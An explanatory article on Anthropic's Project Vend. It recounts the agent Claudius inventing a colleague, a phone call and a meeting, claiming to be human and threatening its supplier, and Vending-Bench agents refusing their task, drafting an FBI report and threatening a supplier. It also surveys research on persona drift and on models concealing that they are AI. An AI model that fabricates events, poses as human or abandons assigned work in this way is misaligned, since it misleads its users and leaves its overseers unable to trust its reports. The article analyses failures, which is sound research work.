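# Claudius's invented supplier dispute and claim to be human in Anthropic's Project Vend

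## What happened to Claudius on 31 March and 1 April 2025?

In the Project Vend experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety, let one of Anthropic's Claude language models, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. On 31 March and 1 April 2025, Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, threatened to replace the firm that restocked its shelves, wrote that it had visited the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, and told customers it would appear in person in a blue blazer and a red tie. It then went back to running the shop.

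### The shop and its keeper

For about a month, Claudius ran a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report of 27 June 2025, includes an excerpt from Claudius's instructions. Under these instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if that balance fell below zero. The instructions also stated that Claudius was "a digital agent". It could hire "the kind humans at Andon Labs" by the hour for physical tasks such as restocking or inspecting the machine, and could ask them questions for free.

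An agent, in this sense, is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as search or messaging, to carry out a task. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, e-mail wholesalers and Andon Labs, talk with its customers (Anthropic employees) on the workplace messaging service Slack, and change the prices at the checkout. It could also keep notes. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time (its context window), and the shop's full history would not have fit. Claudius therefore had to record balances, cash-flow projections and anything else worth keeping in notes that it could look up later. Because Claudius wrote these notes itself, an entry could be false.

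Engineers call the instructions, tools, notes and procedures built around a model so that it can work as an agent its scaffolding. Claudius's was rough. Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explained in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode of June 2026, that they had put the first version together in about three days. They took nearly the same code as Vending-Bench, their simulated vending-machine business for testing agents over long runs, and swapped out the simulated parts. They expected Claudius to study the sales figures and pick snacks accordingly. They had not designed it to take orders at all, but Anthropic's staff ordered things anyway, the odder the better. (Petersson also remembered the model as Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic's report, written much closer to the time, is the better authority on that.)

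Anthropic and Andon Labs kept part of the arrangement from Claudius. Its e-mail tool sent messages over Slack and could not send real e-mail. Andon Labs, which Claudius knew as hired help for lifting and carrying, also played the wholesaler from which Claudius ordered its stock. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the arrangement slightly differently, saying that people intercepted and reviewed the e-mails before anything reached the outside world. In both accounts, Claudius could not contact a supplier privately. Anthropic says Claudius discovered that its e-mail was really Slack, but does not say when.

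Claudius also produced a more ordinary hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact). Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had invented. This was a single wrong detail, like the false references and phone numbers that chatbots sometimes give. At the end of March, Claudius made a series of false statements, some of them to defend others.

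### The two days in Anthropic's account

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking plans with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person worked there, Claudius became "quite irked", in Anthropic's words, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During exchanges that continued overnight, Claudius wrote that it had "visited 742 Evergreen Terrace", the home address of the fictional Simpsons family, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Anthropic writes that Claudius then seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human".

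In a footnote to that last remark, Anthropic noted that Claudius's system prompt, the standing instructions it worked under, had explicitly told it that it was a digital agent. *FOG* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the footnote along with the company's text. One sentence in the instructions about Claudius's relationship with Andon Labs contrasted a digital shopkeeper with human helpers, and what Claudius wrote that night contradicted it.

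On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic says Claudius was alarmed by "the identity confusion" but quotes none of the e-mails, so it is unclear what Claudius wanted security to do.

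Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after the date, 1 April, gave it an explanation. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security in which someone told it that it had been altered, as an April Fools' joke, to believe it was a real person. No such meeting took place, and nobody at Anthropic had planned a joke. Claudius passed the explanation on to the employees, who were baffled, and returned to normal operation. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off.

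The episode ended much as it had begun, with Claudius inventing a conversation with a colleague. The invented conversation with Sarah had put Claudius at odds with the people it was dealing with, who knew that she did not exist, but the invented meeting with security gave it a story that let it agree with them again. Claudius's return to work is no evidence that it had worked out which events of the two days were real.

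### A quarrel over service

*What Is Claude?*, by the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, gave a rather different account in The New Yorker in February 2026. In this account, several customers had written to complain that their orders had not arrived. Claudius then e-mailed the firm's management to complain about one of the workers assigned to help it, accusing the worker of "unprofessional language and tone". It threatened to "consider alternate service providers" unless somebody answered for this behavior. It said it had already telephoned the firm's main office to complain.

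Backlund tried to calm things down. "you have hallucinated the phone call if im honest with you", he wrote, pointing out that Andon did not have a main office. Claudius replied that it distinctly recalled appearing in person at Andon's headquarters, at 742 Evergreen Terrace. Lewis-Kraus does not mention Sarah in his account of the quarrel, and next describes the return to normal business.

The two versions differ on what prompted the threat. In Anthropic's, Claudius invents Sarah, a real person corrects it, and Claudius responds with the threat. The dispute has no basis outside what Claudius wrote. In the New Yorker's, Claudius's e-mail begins by complaining about late orders, which were real, and a helper's conduct. A human manager with unhappy customers might well have made the same complaint. Claudius then makes the threat and cites the phone call to support its complaint.

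Lewis-Kraus later gave a version that includes nearly everything in both accounts, in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), a radio interview recorded that same month. He said that Claudius had been struggling with shipping delays, which were mostly its own fault, and had asked Andon Labs for help. When the help seemed inadequate, it threatened to go elsewhere. It then hallucinated an interaction with a fake Andon employee and got upset about that too. He did not name the employee, who is almost certainly Sarah. His version puts the threat before the invention, the reverse of Anthropic's order.

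An Andon Labs speaker who received the messages described them in an Anthropic video of December 2025, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*. Claudius had addressed him as Axel, and he is evidently Backlund. He recalled that overnight Claudius had become "quite concerned" that the firm was not responding fast enough and had wanted to break off relations. As he remembered it, Claudius wrote of a productive partnership and then added, "it's time for me to move on and find other suppliers." He did not mention Sarah either.

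Backlund and Lewis-Kraus both describe a complaint about service, and only Anthropic's written report gives the correction about Sarah as the trigger. I would not conclude from this that the report is wrong.

One account quotes Claudius's threat as "alternative options for restocking services" and another as "alternate service providers". Both read like text copied from messages, which suggests that Claudius made the threat more than once during a long night of exchanges. If so, the late orders could have prompted one threat and the correction about Sarah another. The worker with the "unprofessional" tone might even be the real employee who said that Sarah did not exist, but this is a guess that no published account confirms.

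The accounts differ less about the address. In Anthropic's account, Claudius said it had gone there to sign a contract, but Anthropic doesn't say whose premises they were. Lewis-Kraus wrote that Claudius gave the address as Andon's headquarters, and on Fresh Air he combined the two versions, saying that Claudius claimed to have visited the headquarters to sign. These statements are compatible, but the New Yorker's sequence also explains why the address came up. Backlund had just written that the firm had no main office, and Claudius replied with a street address for one.

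Neither version is reliable on every detail. For example, Anthropic writes that Claudius told customers to pay into the Venmo account, whereas Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius made payments to it. Anthropic was closer to the events and had the messages, but Lewis-Kraus also seems to have worked from the text of Backlund's reply, since he quotes it with its missing capitals and apostrophe. The evidence doesn't firmly favor either version of the order of events on the night of 31 March.

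### The blazer and the way back

Everyone who describes the outfit agrees on a blue blazer and a red tie. They agree less on what Claudius was telling people when it mentioned them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, gave his version in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, from November 2025. An employee had asked about the status of an order. Claudius answered, in Graham's paraphrase, that the employee could come down to the eighth floor and would notice it there, in the blazer and tie. (The e-mail to the FBI in that headline often gets attached to the events of 31 March, but it belongs to a simulation run before the office shop opened.)

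In Graham's account, Claudius claimed to be already standing on the eighth floor. In Anthropic's written report, Claudius's promise of a delivery came on the morning of 1 April. In the Learning Library transcript, Claudius announced that it would come to the shop the next day to answer questions, which would put the first mention of the blazer on the evening or night of 31 March. When people pointed out in the morning that Claudius was not there, it replied that it had been there and they had simply missed each other, an exchange that appears in the transcript but not in the written report.

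Claudius's claim that it had already been at the shop is worse than its promise to appear in a blazer. The promise could pass for a joke or an exaggerated customer service phrase, but the claim was a false report of a past event, made to people who had been able to look for themselves. As with the claimed visit to Evergreen Terrace and the claimed phone call to the main office, Claudius invented a memory when challenged on a fact.

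The accounts also differ on how Claudius came to notice that it was April Fools' Day. Anthropic writes that Claudius "eventually realized" what day it was, but the speaker in the video says somebody pointed it out. The difference matters because it bears on whether Claudius recovered without help. The speaker does not identify the person, and neither account quotes the message that first mentioned the date.

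### Words and actions

Almost everything on record from the two days is something Claudius wrote. It wrote that it had spoken with Sarah, telephoned an office, signed a contract and stood in the shop, and that it would deliver goods and might change suppliers. All it did with its tools to any effect was send messages to Andon Labs and customers, try repeatedly to e-mail security, and record in its notes a meeting that never happened.

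No account reports that Claudius carried out the threat. It probably could not have got far, because its e-mail tool had no connection to the outside world and the wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs. The same limit applies to its e-mails to security. Anthropic says Claudius "tried to send" them, but does not report whether any reached a security officer or whether anyone had to respond.

The accounts record no injury, and no loss of money or stock from the episode. Claudius lost money that spring for other reasons. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then sold for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports that Claudius lost seventeen per cent of its net worth on a single day in April, and places the craze for tungsten cubes after the quarrel with Andon. An employee's made-up discount code contributed to the loss.

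The episode took up people's time and caused some confusion. Andon's staff spent part of a night arguing with Claudius about events that had not occurred, and according to the Learning Library transcript, people noticed that the promised shopkeeper had not turned up. Claudius's complaint about an employee's tone came closest to harming someone. If the employee was real, Claudius reported them to their employer during a run of fabrications. The complaint had no recorded consequence, because the employer knew what kind of complainant Claudius was. Anthropic warns that future deployments could distress customers and coworkers, and stresses that Claudius's suspicion of Andon was brief and arose in a controlled experiment.

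There is good evidence that Claudius wrote as a human would and kept this up under questioning, but the claim that it believed it was human is an inference from its messages. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claudius had "claimed it was a human wearing a blue blazer", which describes only what it wrote. The June report does mention belief, but in its account of the invented meeting, where Claudius supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person. The best-known description of its state of mind therefore comes from Claudius's own note about a meeting that never took place.

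A complete log would settle several of these points, above all whether the threat or the invention came first. The published accounts contain one screenshot, some quoted phrases and the recollections of people who were there. Even those closest to the project may not have read everything. Backlund said in Latent Space that Andon skims its agents' logs and occasionally has models read them, and that it is "probably missing some things".

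## Why did Claudius invent these events and speak as a human?

Nobody has established why Claudius did this. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had triggered the confusion and that it was not clear how Claudius had recovered. In November, Anderson Cooper of CBS News asked Logan Graham how Claudius came to think it wore a blazer and tie. Graham said his team was working hard on questions like that, "but we just genuinely don't know."

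There are several candidate explanations, some of them from Anthropic's researchers, but no published work tests any of them on Claudius, for example by replaying its logs with one message changed. Explaining why a model would describe itself as human does not necessarily explain why it would invent Sarah, and explaining both would still not show why the trouble came at the end of March rather than two weeks earlier.

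### An owner with a home office

The only possible cause Anthropic named in its report was the setup, parts of which it called "somewhat deceptive". Claudius had discovered that its e-mail was really Slack. That gave it some reason to distrust the people around it, and it did turn on Andon Labs, but distrust of a supplier doesn't explain why it claimed to wear a blazer. Anthropic also doesn't date the discovery, so it may have come after the quarrel.

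Claudius's role is a more promising explanation. Its instructions made it the "owner" of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address, a "home office" at a street address and helpers whom it paid by the hour. Nearly everything written about such owners is about humans. A model trained on that writing will tend to describe an owner doing what a human owner does, such as making phone calls, signing contracts and visiting the shop. Only a few words in the instructions ("You are a digital agent") indicated that Claudius was not human.

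The instructions may also help explain why Claudius gave the Simpsons' address. The published excerpt includes Andon's e-mail address and hourly fee, but no street address. When Axel Backlund wrote that the firm had no main office, Claudius may have had no address to draw on, and it produced a famous one from American television. This is a guess, though models often hallucinate by filling a gap with something familiar.

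Experiments show that a role can override a model's usual readiness to say it is an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested three models, including Claude 3.7, the generation Claudius ran on. Researchers told the models to keep up a human persona, then put five challenges to them, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI.

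*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports a larger audit of 19,200 responses from sixteen open-weight models. Models that readily called themselves AI under neutral instructions did so much less often when the researchers assigned them a profession. Some described medical school and surgical residencies when asked how they had acquired their knowledge. Neither a model's size nor its honesty in one profession was a good predictor of its honesty in another.

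In both studies, however, the prompts assigned the human role, but Claudius's instructions told it that it was digital. The experiments help explain how Claudius could keep claiming to be human under direct questioning, but not why it started. The instructions don't explain the timing either, unless something else changed at the end of March, because Claudius had presumably had them from the start.

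### Inventions that become premises

A language model writes each message by continuing the text it is given. For Claudius, that text included its own earlier messages and any notes it had looked up, and it had no separate memory of the past to check them against. Once the text included a conversation with Sarah, a later message that assumed she existed was a natural continuation.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then altered the history so that a chosen share of the model's own earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even the largest models they tested, which were nearly perfect at that turn after an error-free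 history, did worse after a faulty one. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a run of mistakes with more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also found that some Qwen3 models were an exception. These models had been trained to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. They did no worse even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling other models to write out their reasoning did not protect them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, and Anthropic does not say whether it was on for Claudius. Adding numbers is also very different from inventing colleagues, although Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic agent tasks.

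Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a case much closer to Claudius's, in which nobody planted the error. A Gemini model playing an early Pokémon game fixated on an item, TEA, that exists only in the game's later remakes. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for the way such false statements could get into the model's goals and its summaries of the game. They often took a very long time to undo, and in the meantime the model would ignore common sense and keep repeating them. Like the Simpsons' address, TEA appeared in the model's training data but was wrong for its situation.

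An agent can also write false notes without having a breakdown. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 notes that two memory systems had written about long conversations. Even after a wide search, 17 to 21 per cent of the notes had no support in the earlier conversation. Other models that checked the notes accepted 59 to 89 per cent of the unsupported ones. A typical error, such as recording a plan as something already done, is far milder than inventing a meeting, but an agent that later reads either kind of note cannot tell from the note itself that it is false.

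In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) planted false facts to measure how much storing them harms an agent's later answers. In their artificial test, half of the facts offered to the agent were false. The agent scored 0.47 out of 1 on later questions when it stored everything, and 0.84 when a filter kept out nearly all the false facts.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a mistaken lesson from an agent's memory may not be enough, because the agent may already have acted on it and can then draw the same lesson again from the record of what it did. The links they found between earlier and later lessons are consistent with such a loop but do not prove it. In Claudius's case, nobody is known to have deleted anything. The Andon employee who said that Sarah did not exist added a message to the conversation, and the invented messages stayed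 there.

This is the best explanation for why the episode lasted overnight. It doesn't require the context window to overflow, which fits Andon's experience with its simulated shops, where breakdowns were not correlated with full memory. But it doesn't explain where Sarah came from, because it applies only once there is a false statement to build on. The evidence from Claudius's notes is also thin. The one false entry that Anthropic describes is the meeting with security, which came at the end of the episode. It is not known whether Claudius ever mentioned Sarah in its notes.

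### A character made partly of people

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why Claudius's inventions were those of a man in a blazer rather than a confused piece of software, and it uses Claudius as one of its examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah all work at Anthropic, and they say the idea is older than their paper.

In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how texts continue. To do that well, it has to learn how all sorts of people and characters talk and behave. A character that the model speaks as is called a persona. Further training teaches the model to speak by default as one helpful AI character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues hold that this later training refines the Assistant persona, but that a user is still talking to something like a character in a story. The model builds that character partly from human ones,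 and sometimes plays it as if it were literally a person.

Language models commonly speak as if they were human, and Claudius's claim to be wearing a blazer is an extreme case. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In work cited by Marks and colleagues, Chowdhury and others found in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also claimed to have made mistakes while using the laptop, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

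The o3 example suggests that a model can claim to have a body even when it isn't running a shop. Like Claudius, o3 invented an excuse that a person might give in the same situation but that could not be true of a model. A worker who reported a wrong number might say he copied it badly from the screen, and a shopkeeper nobody had seen might say he was there and the customers just missed him.

Marks and colleagues also describe a case that may help explain Claudius's behavior, though they do not apply it to the shop. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes, then apologized. Their best guess is that the model was trying to play a character about whom it had learned incompatible things, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. Claudius's instructions nearly contradicted each other, since they made it both an owner with a home office and a digital agent.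 If the same explanation applies, its claims to be human might have been a poor attempt to play both parts at once.

Besides odd remarks, research also supports the theory. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it began to express a wish to harm people, as if the training had taught it to play a malicious character. Others have found that models represent the Assistant with the same internal features they use for characters in ordinary text.

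The theory's authors are nevertheless "overall unsure" how complete it is. They do not know whether later training also gives a model goals that belong to no persona, or whether the theory will still hold as that training increases. They also say it is often hard to tell whether a given behavior supports the theory. That is a weakness here, because the theory fits Claudius's claim that it would wear a blazer, but would have fit a month without such a claim equally well.

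### Drift away from the Assistant

If the Assistant is one persona among many, a model might move away from it during a conversation. Researchers call this persona drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure it inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and compared it with the activity when the model answered as itself. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant, which sat at one extreme. The researchers' "Assistant Axis" runs from the average role to the Assistant.

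They could also push a model along this line by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When pushed away from the Assistant, it said it was "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. When told it was an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. This closely resembles Claudius's claim to be human, but not every model responded this way. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma seldom claimed to be human.

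Nobody pushed Claudius in this way, so the study's conversations are more relevant to its case. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user was in emotional difficulty, as in therapy, or wanted to discuss the nature of AI.

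Claudius's daily work was stocking, pricing and answering customers about their orders, much like the practical, limited requests that kept the models from drifting. On this evidence, an agent running a shop should be among the least likely to drift. On 1 April, however, employees told Claudius that a language model cannot wear clothes. Their objections look more like the conversations that made the models drift, because they concerned what Claudius was.

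But they came too late to be the cause. By then Claudius had already claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace and promised to appear in a blazer. It had brought up Sarah in connection with restocking, and in Graham's account it mentioned the blazer because somebody asked about an order. The pressure was also in the opposite direction. Users in the study pressed the models to drop the "I'm constrained by my training" routine, whereas Anthropic's staff were insisting that Claudius was a program.

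Another of the study's conversations fits better. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Qwen moved further from the Assistant when the user asked about its background, which required it to make up a past, and moved back when the user asked for practical explanations. When Andon's staff disputed Claudius's phone call, Claudius also had to account for its past, although they had not asked for its life story.

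The study also gives a reason to doubt that drift kept Claudius in a human role all night. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its position a turn earlier. An agent that has drifted should therefore return soon after an ordinary request. For the human claims to last from evening to morning, either the messages Claudius received or its own earlier inventions must have kept prompting them.

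None of the three models was a Claude model or was doing a month-long job. The accounts of Project Vend include no measurements of Claudius's internal activity, so whether Claudius drifted in this sense is unknown.

### Did Claudius "believe" anything?

Anthropic titled its account of the episode "Identity crisis" and wrote that Claudius "became alarmed". One can object that a program that predicts text has no identity to lose and cannot feel alarm. On this view, the wording makes a series of bad predictions sound like an illness, and it seems to explain Claudius's behavior when it only describes it.

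Marks and colleagues agree that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to the language model, but they think it is sensible to attribute them to the characters the model writes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares these characters to Hamlet, whose psychology people discuss without supposing that he is real. Similarly, "Claudius was alarmed" can describe the character in the messages while leaving open whether the system felt anything.

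I think the reply succeeds for "alarmed" and "irked", which describe the tone of what Claudius wrote. "Believed" is harder to defend, because we can't tell from the messages whether the character was sincere. When the shopkeeper said that customers had just missed him, he might have been mistaken, or he might have been bluffing to save face. Or the model may have written him so badly that the question has no answer. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the claim, since a model of this kind can correctly answer, if asked, that software does not wear ties.

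Researchers who found chatbots inventing surgical residencies called this "credential fabrication", by which they meant the behavior, not an intent to deceive. A similar term would also suit Claudius's claim to be human.

### Why April Fools' Day could help

Anthropic says only that the date "seemed to provide it with a pathway out". The explanations above may explain how, but nobody has tested this either.

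By the morning of 1 April, the text in front of Claudius contained a contradiction. Claudius had written that it was a person, which contradicted its instructions and what everyone it dealt with had said. Admitting that it had made everything up would have resolved this, but would have broken sharply with a long run of its own messages. The prank explanation avoided that break, because if somebody had altered Claudius to think it was human, it could have written all those messages in good faith and still be an AI. Claudius also did not have to correct anything it had said about Sarah or Evergreen Terrace. Language models are also trained on many stories in which somebody says absurd things on 1 April and it all turns out to be a joke.

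Once the invented meeting with security was in Claudius's notes, later messages could build on it, just as they had built on the earlier inventions. This time the invention implied that Claudius was an AI with a shop to run. Customers presumably went back to asking for snacks, and in the models Lu and colleagues studied, practical requests like these favored the Assistant.

This account doesn't explain why the change came partway through 1 April rather than at midnight, unless Claudius needed someone to point out the date, as the speaker in Anthropic's video recalled. In the middle of March, Claudius would not have had this excuse, and nobody knows how long it would have kept claiming to be human.

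## Was it a one-off, or do agents break down this way on long tasks?

Andon Labs had watched an agent threaten a supplier that had done nothing wrong before Claudius invented Sarah. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes how nine language models ran a simulated vending machine. It was published in February, the month before the trouble in Anthropic's office. The office shop ran on nearly the same code, so the paper's results were the best available guide to how Claudius might fail.

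### A vending machine with $500

Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered stock by e-mailing wholesalers. Another model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula decided what customers bought. A second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. The main agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, though it could keep notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model did five runs. One human, who had never seen the task, played the same game for five hours.

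The score was net worth, which was cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, far above the human's $844.05, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Comparing worst runs is a little unfair to the models, because they had five runs each and the human had only one. The human guessed that they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

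The differences between runs of the same model are more informative. With the same instructions and the same $500, Sonnet increased its net worth in three runs but not in the other two. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended, Sonnet after 82 per cent of the run and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku after 13 per cent.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

The breakdowns usually began with a delivery. When an agent ordered stock, the supplier e-mailed a confirmation with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had come, although they might not arrive until later in the day. It told its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error because the goods were not there. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again that afternoon. Instead, it made up a reason for the error, such as a system failure or a dishonest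 supplier, and acted on it.

In its shortest run, Sonnet made this mistake and also got a rule wrong. It treated ten days without a sale as failure, but the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, Sonnet treated the charges as theft and wrote an e-mail to the FBI reporting a cybercrime. CBS News reported that the e-mail was never sent.

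The program prompted Sonnet to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, writing that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It later wrote that the laws of physics made the business impossible. The run continued for almost 700 messages after the refusal. In one of them, Sonnet put the "stolen" money at $24, or twelve days' fees, and the remainder at $476. Sonnet's worst result was a net worth of exactly $476, so it almost certainly came from this run.

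Other models reacted differently to much the same mistake. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of using them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

### Threats to a supplier who had delivered

Haiku's breakdown most resembles Claudius's quarrel with Andon Labs. Haiku paid a supplier named Adrian Everett $272.50 for goods. It checked its inventory once, before they arrived, and wrongly concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. It e-mailed him every day threatening legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's notice. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, nearly all of it for the destruction of its business. It later planned "total nuclear legal intervention".

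Haiku and Claudius both turned on a business partner over something that had not happened, and both persisted. Haiku had placed and paid for a real order, and its inventory was empty when it looked, but it drew a conclusion too early and never checked it. Claudius's dispute, in Anthropic's account, started from a conversation with Sarah that never took place. Claudius had no message to reread or storeroom to inspect, and the only evidence against it was the word of the people it was arguing with.

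If the New Yorker's version is right and the quarrel grew out of late orders, the two cases are more alike. Even then, no agent in the Vending-Bench excerpts that Backlund and Petersson print claims to have clothes, as Claudius did with its blazer, or to have visited anyone. Most of these excerpts come from failed runs, so they show what kinds of breakdown occurred but not how often.

One excerpt shows an agent recovering. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, and about 700 messages later it was begging for something to do. It then began to narrate its despair as a story, in which the agent reread an old e-mail and noticed from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. Gemini tried again and made some sales. The date had helped it correct a false belief. Claudius was also helped by a date, April Fools' Day, but used it to justify a new false belief.

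### Was full memory to blame?

The agents' limited memory does not seem to explain the breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's memory filled with the average day on which it stopped selling. If full memory caused the breakdowns, models whose memory filled later should have kept selling for longer, but the correlation was only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. In a separate test, agents with larger memories did worse.

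This rules out the simplest explanation, that an agent works well until its memory fills and then promptly collapses. The correlation is weak evidence, because it rests on nine averages and one model accounts for most of the result. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, but its memory did not fill until day 111. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even that would not prove that full memory caused the failures, since a model that gets through more simulated days per message will tend both to fill its memory later and to stop selling later.

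Memory could still have contributed in other ways. Once the 30,000 tokens are full, older text drops out, so an agent may forget an order from weeks earlier. A false belief can also do harm well before the limit is reached. In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, Andon's founders said long context windows can push agents into these loops.

### One error in a thousand steps

Long runs give rare mistakes many chances to happen. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious error at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 0.135, so it has about an 86 per cent chance of making at least one. Bringing that down to 10 per cent would require an error rate of about 1 in 19,000 steps.

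Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to tests by the research organisation METR. The results roughly fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. On that model, an agent that completes Monday's work half the time will complete both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time.

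But independence is a poor assumption, because an agent bases each step partly on what it has already written. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Some of that gap may come from hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout, but Sinha and colleagues' experiments with planted wrong answers show that earlier mistakes can also cause later ones.

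If errors come in bursts, the 86 per cent figure is too high. Suppose the agent still averages one error per 1,000 steps but makes them ten at a time. A burst then starts only once in 10,000 steps, and about 18 per cent of 2,000-step runs contain one. Most runs would look faultless and a few would go badly wrong. An operator who had watched three or four good runs would have little idea whether the next would fail.

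Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption that the risk stays constant after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that it falls. Zhao then proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curves behind this conclusion cannot establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks gave some evidence that the risk rises for five leading models, but only under assumptions that Zhao could not check.

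An agent's ability to recover from errors matters as much as how often it makes them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with made-up numbers in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. Without recovery, the error rate would have to be about five times lower to match that.

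Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, real agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes but still solved 72 per cent of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent.

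Agents can notice an error and still fail to fix it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-use agents had to continue from their own earlier failures. They succeeded in 15.6 per cent of runs where they recognised the error and 12.2 per cent of runs where they did not.

Wang and colleagues also had a Claude model examine 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because every run had failed, the figures don't show how often agents do use such evidence. Haiku didn't act on it when its goods were in the storeroom, and neither did Claudius when it was corrected about Sarah.

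### The lessons Anthropic drew

Anthropic did not predict from this one example that the economy would be full of agents having identity crises, but it thought the episode illustrated how unpredictable models can be in long contexts. Vending-Bench provides good evidence that models are unpredictable, since the same model with the same $500 could run a good business or report its daily fee to the FBI. It provides less evidence that long contexts are the cause, since Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, long before its memory was full.

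Anthropic was also struck by how quickly Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs. It compared this with its researchers' finding that models could be too righteous and over-eager, and so put legitimate businesses at risk. In its safety report on the Claude 4 models the previous month, Anthropic had counted how often models took surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Claudius, did so in 45 of 414 test conversations, many of them designed to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic warned in the report that bold intervention could go wrong when an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

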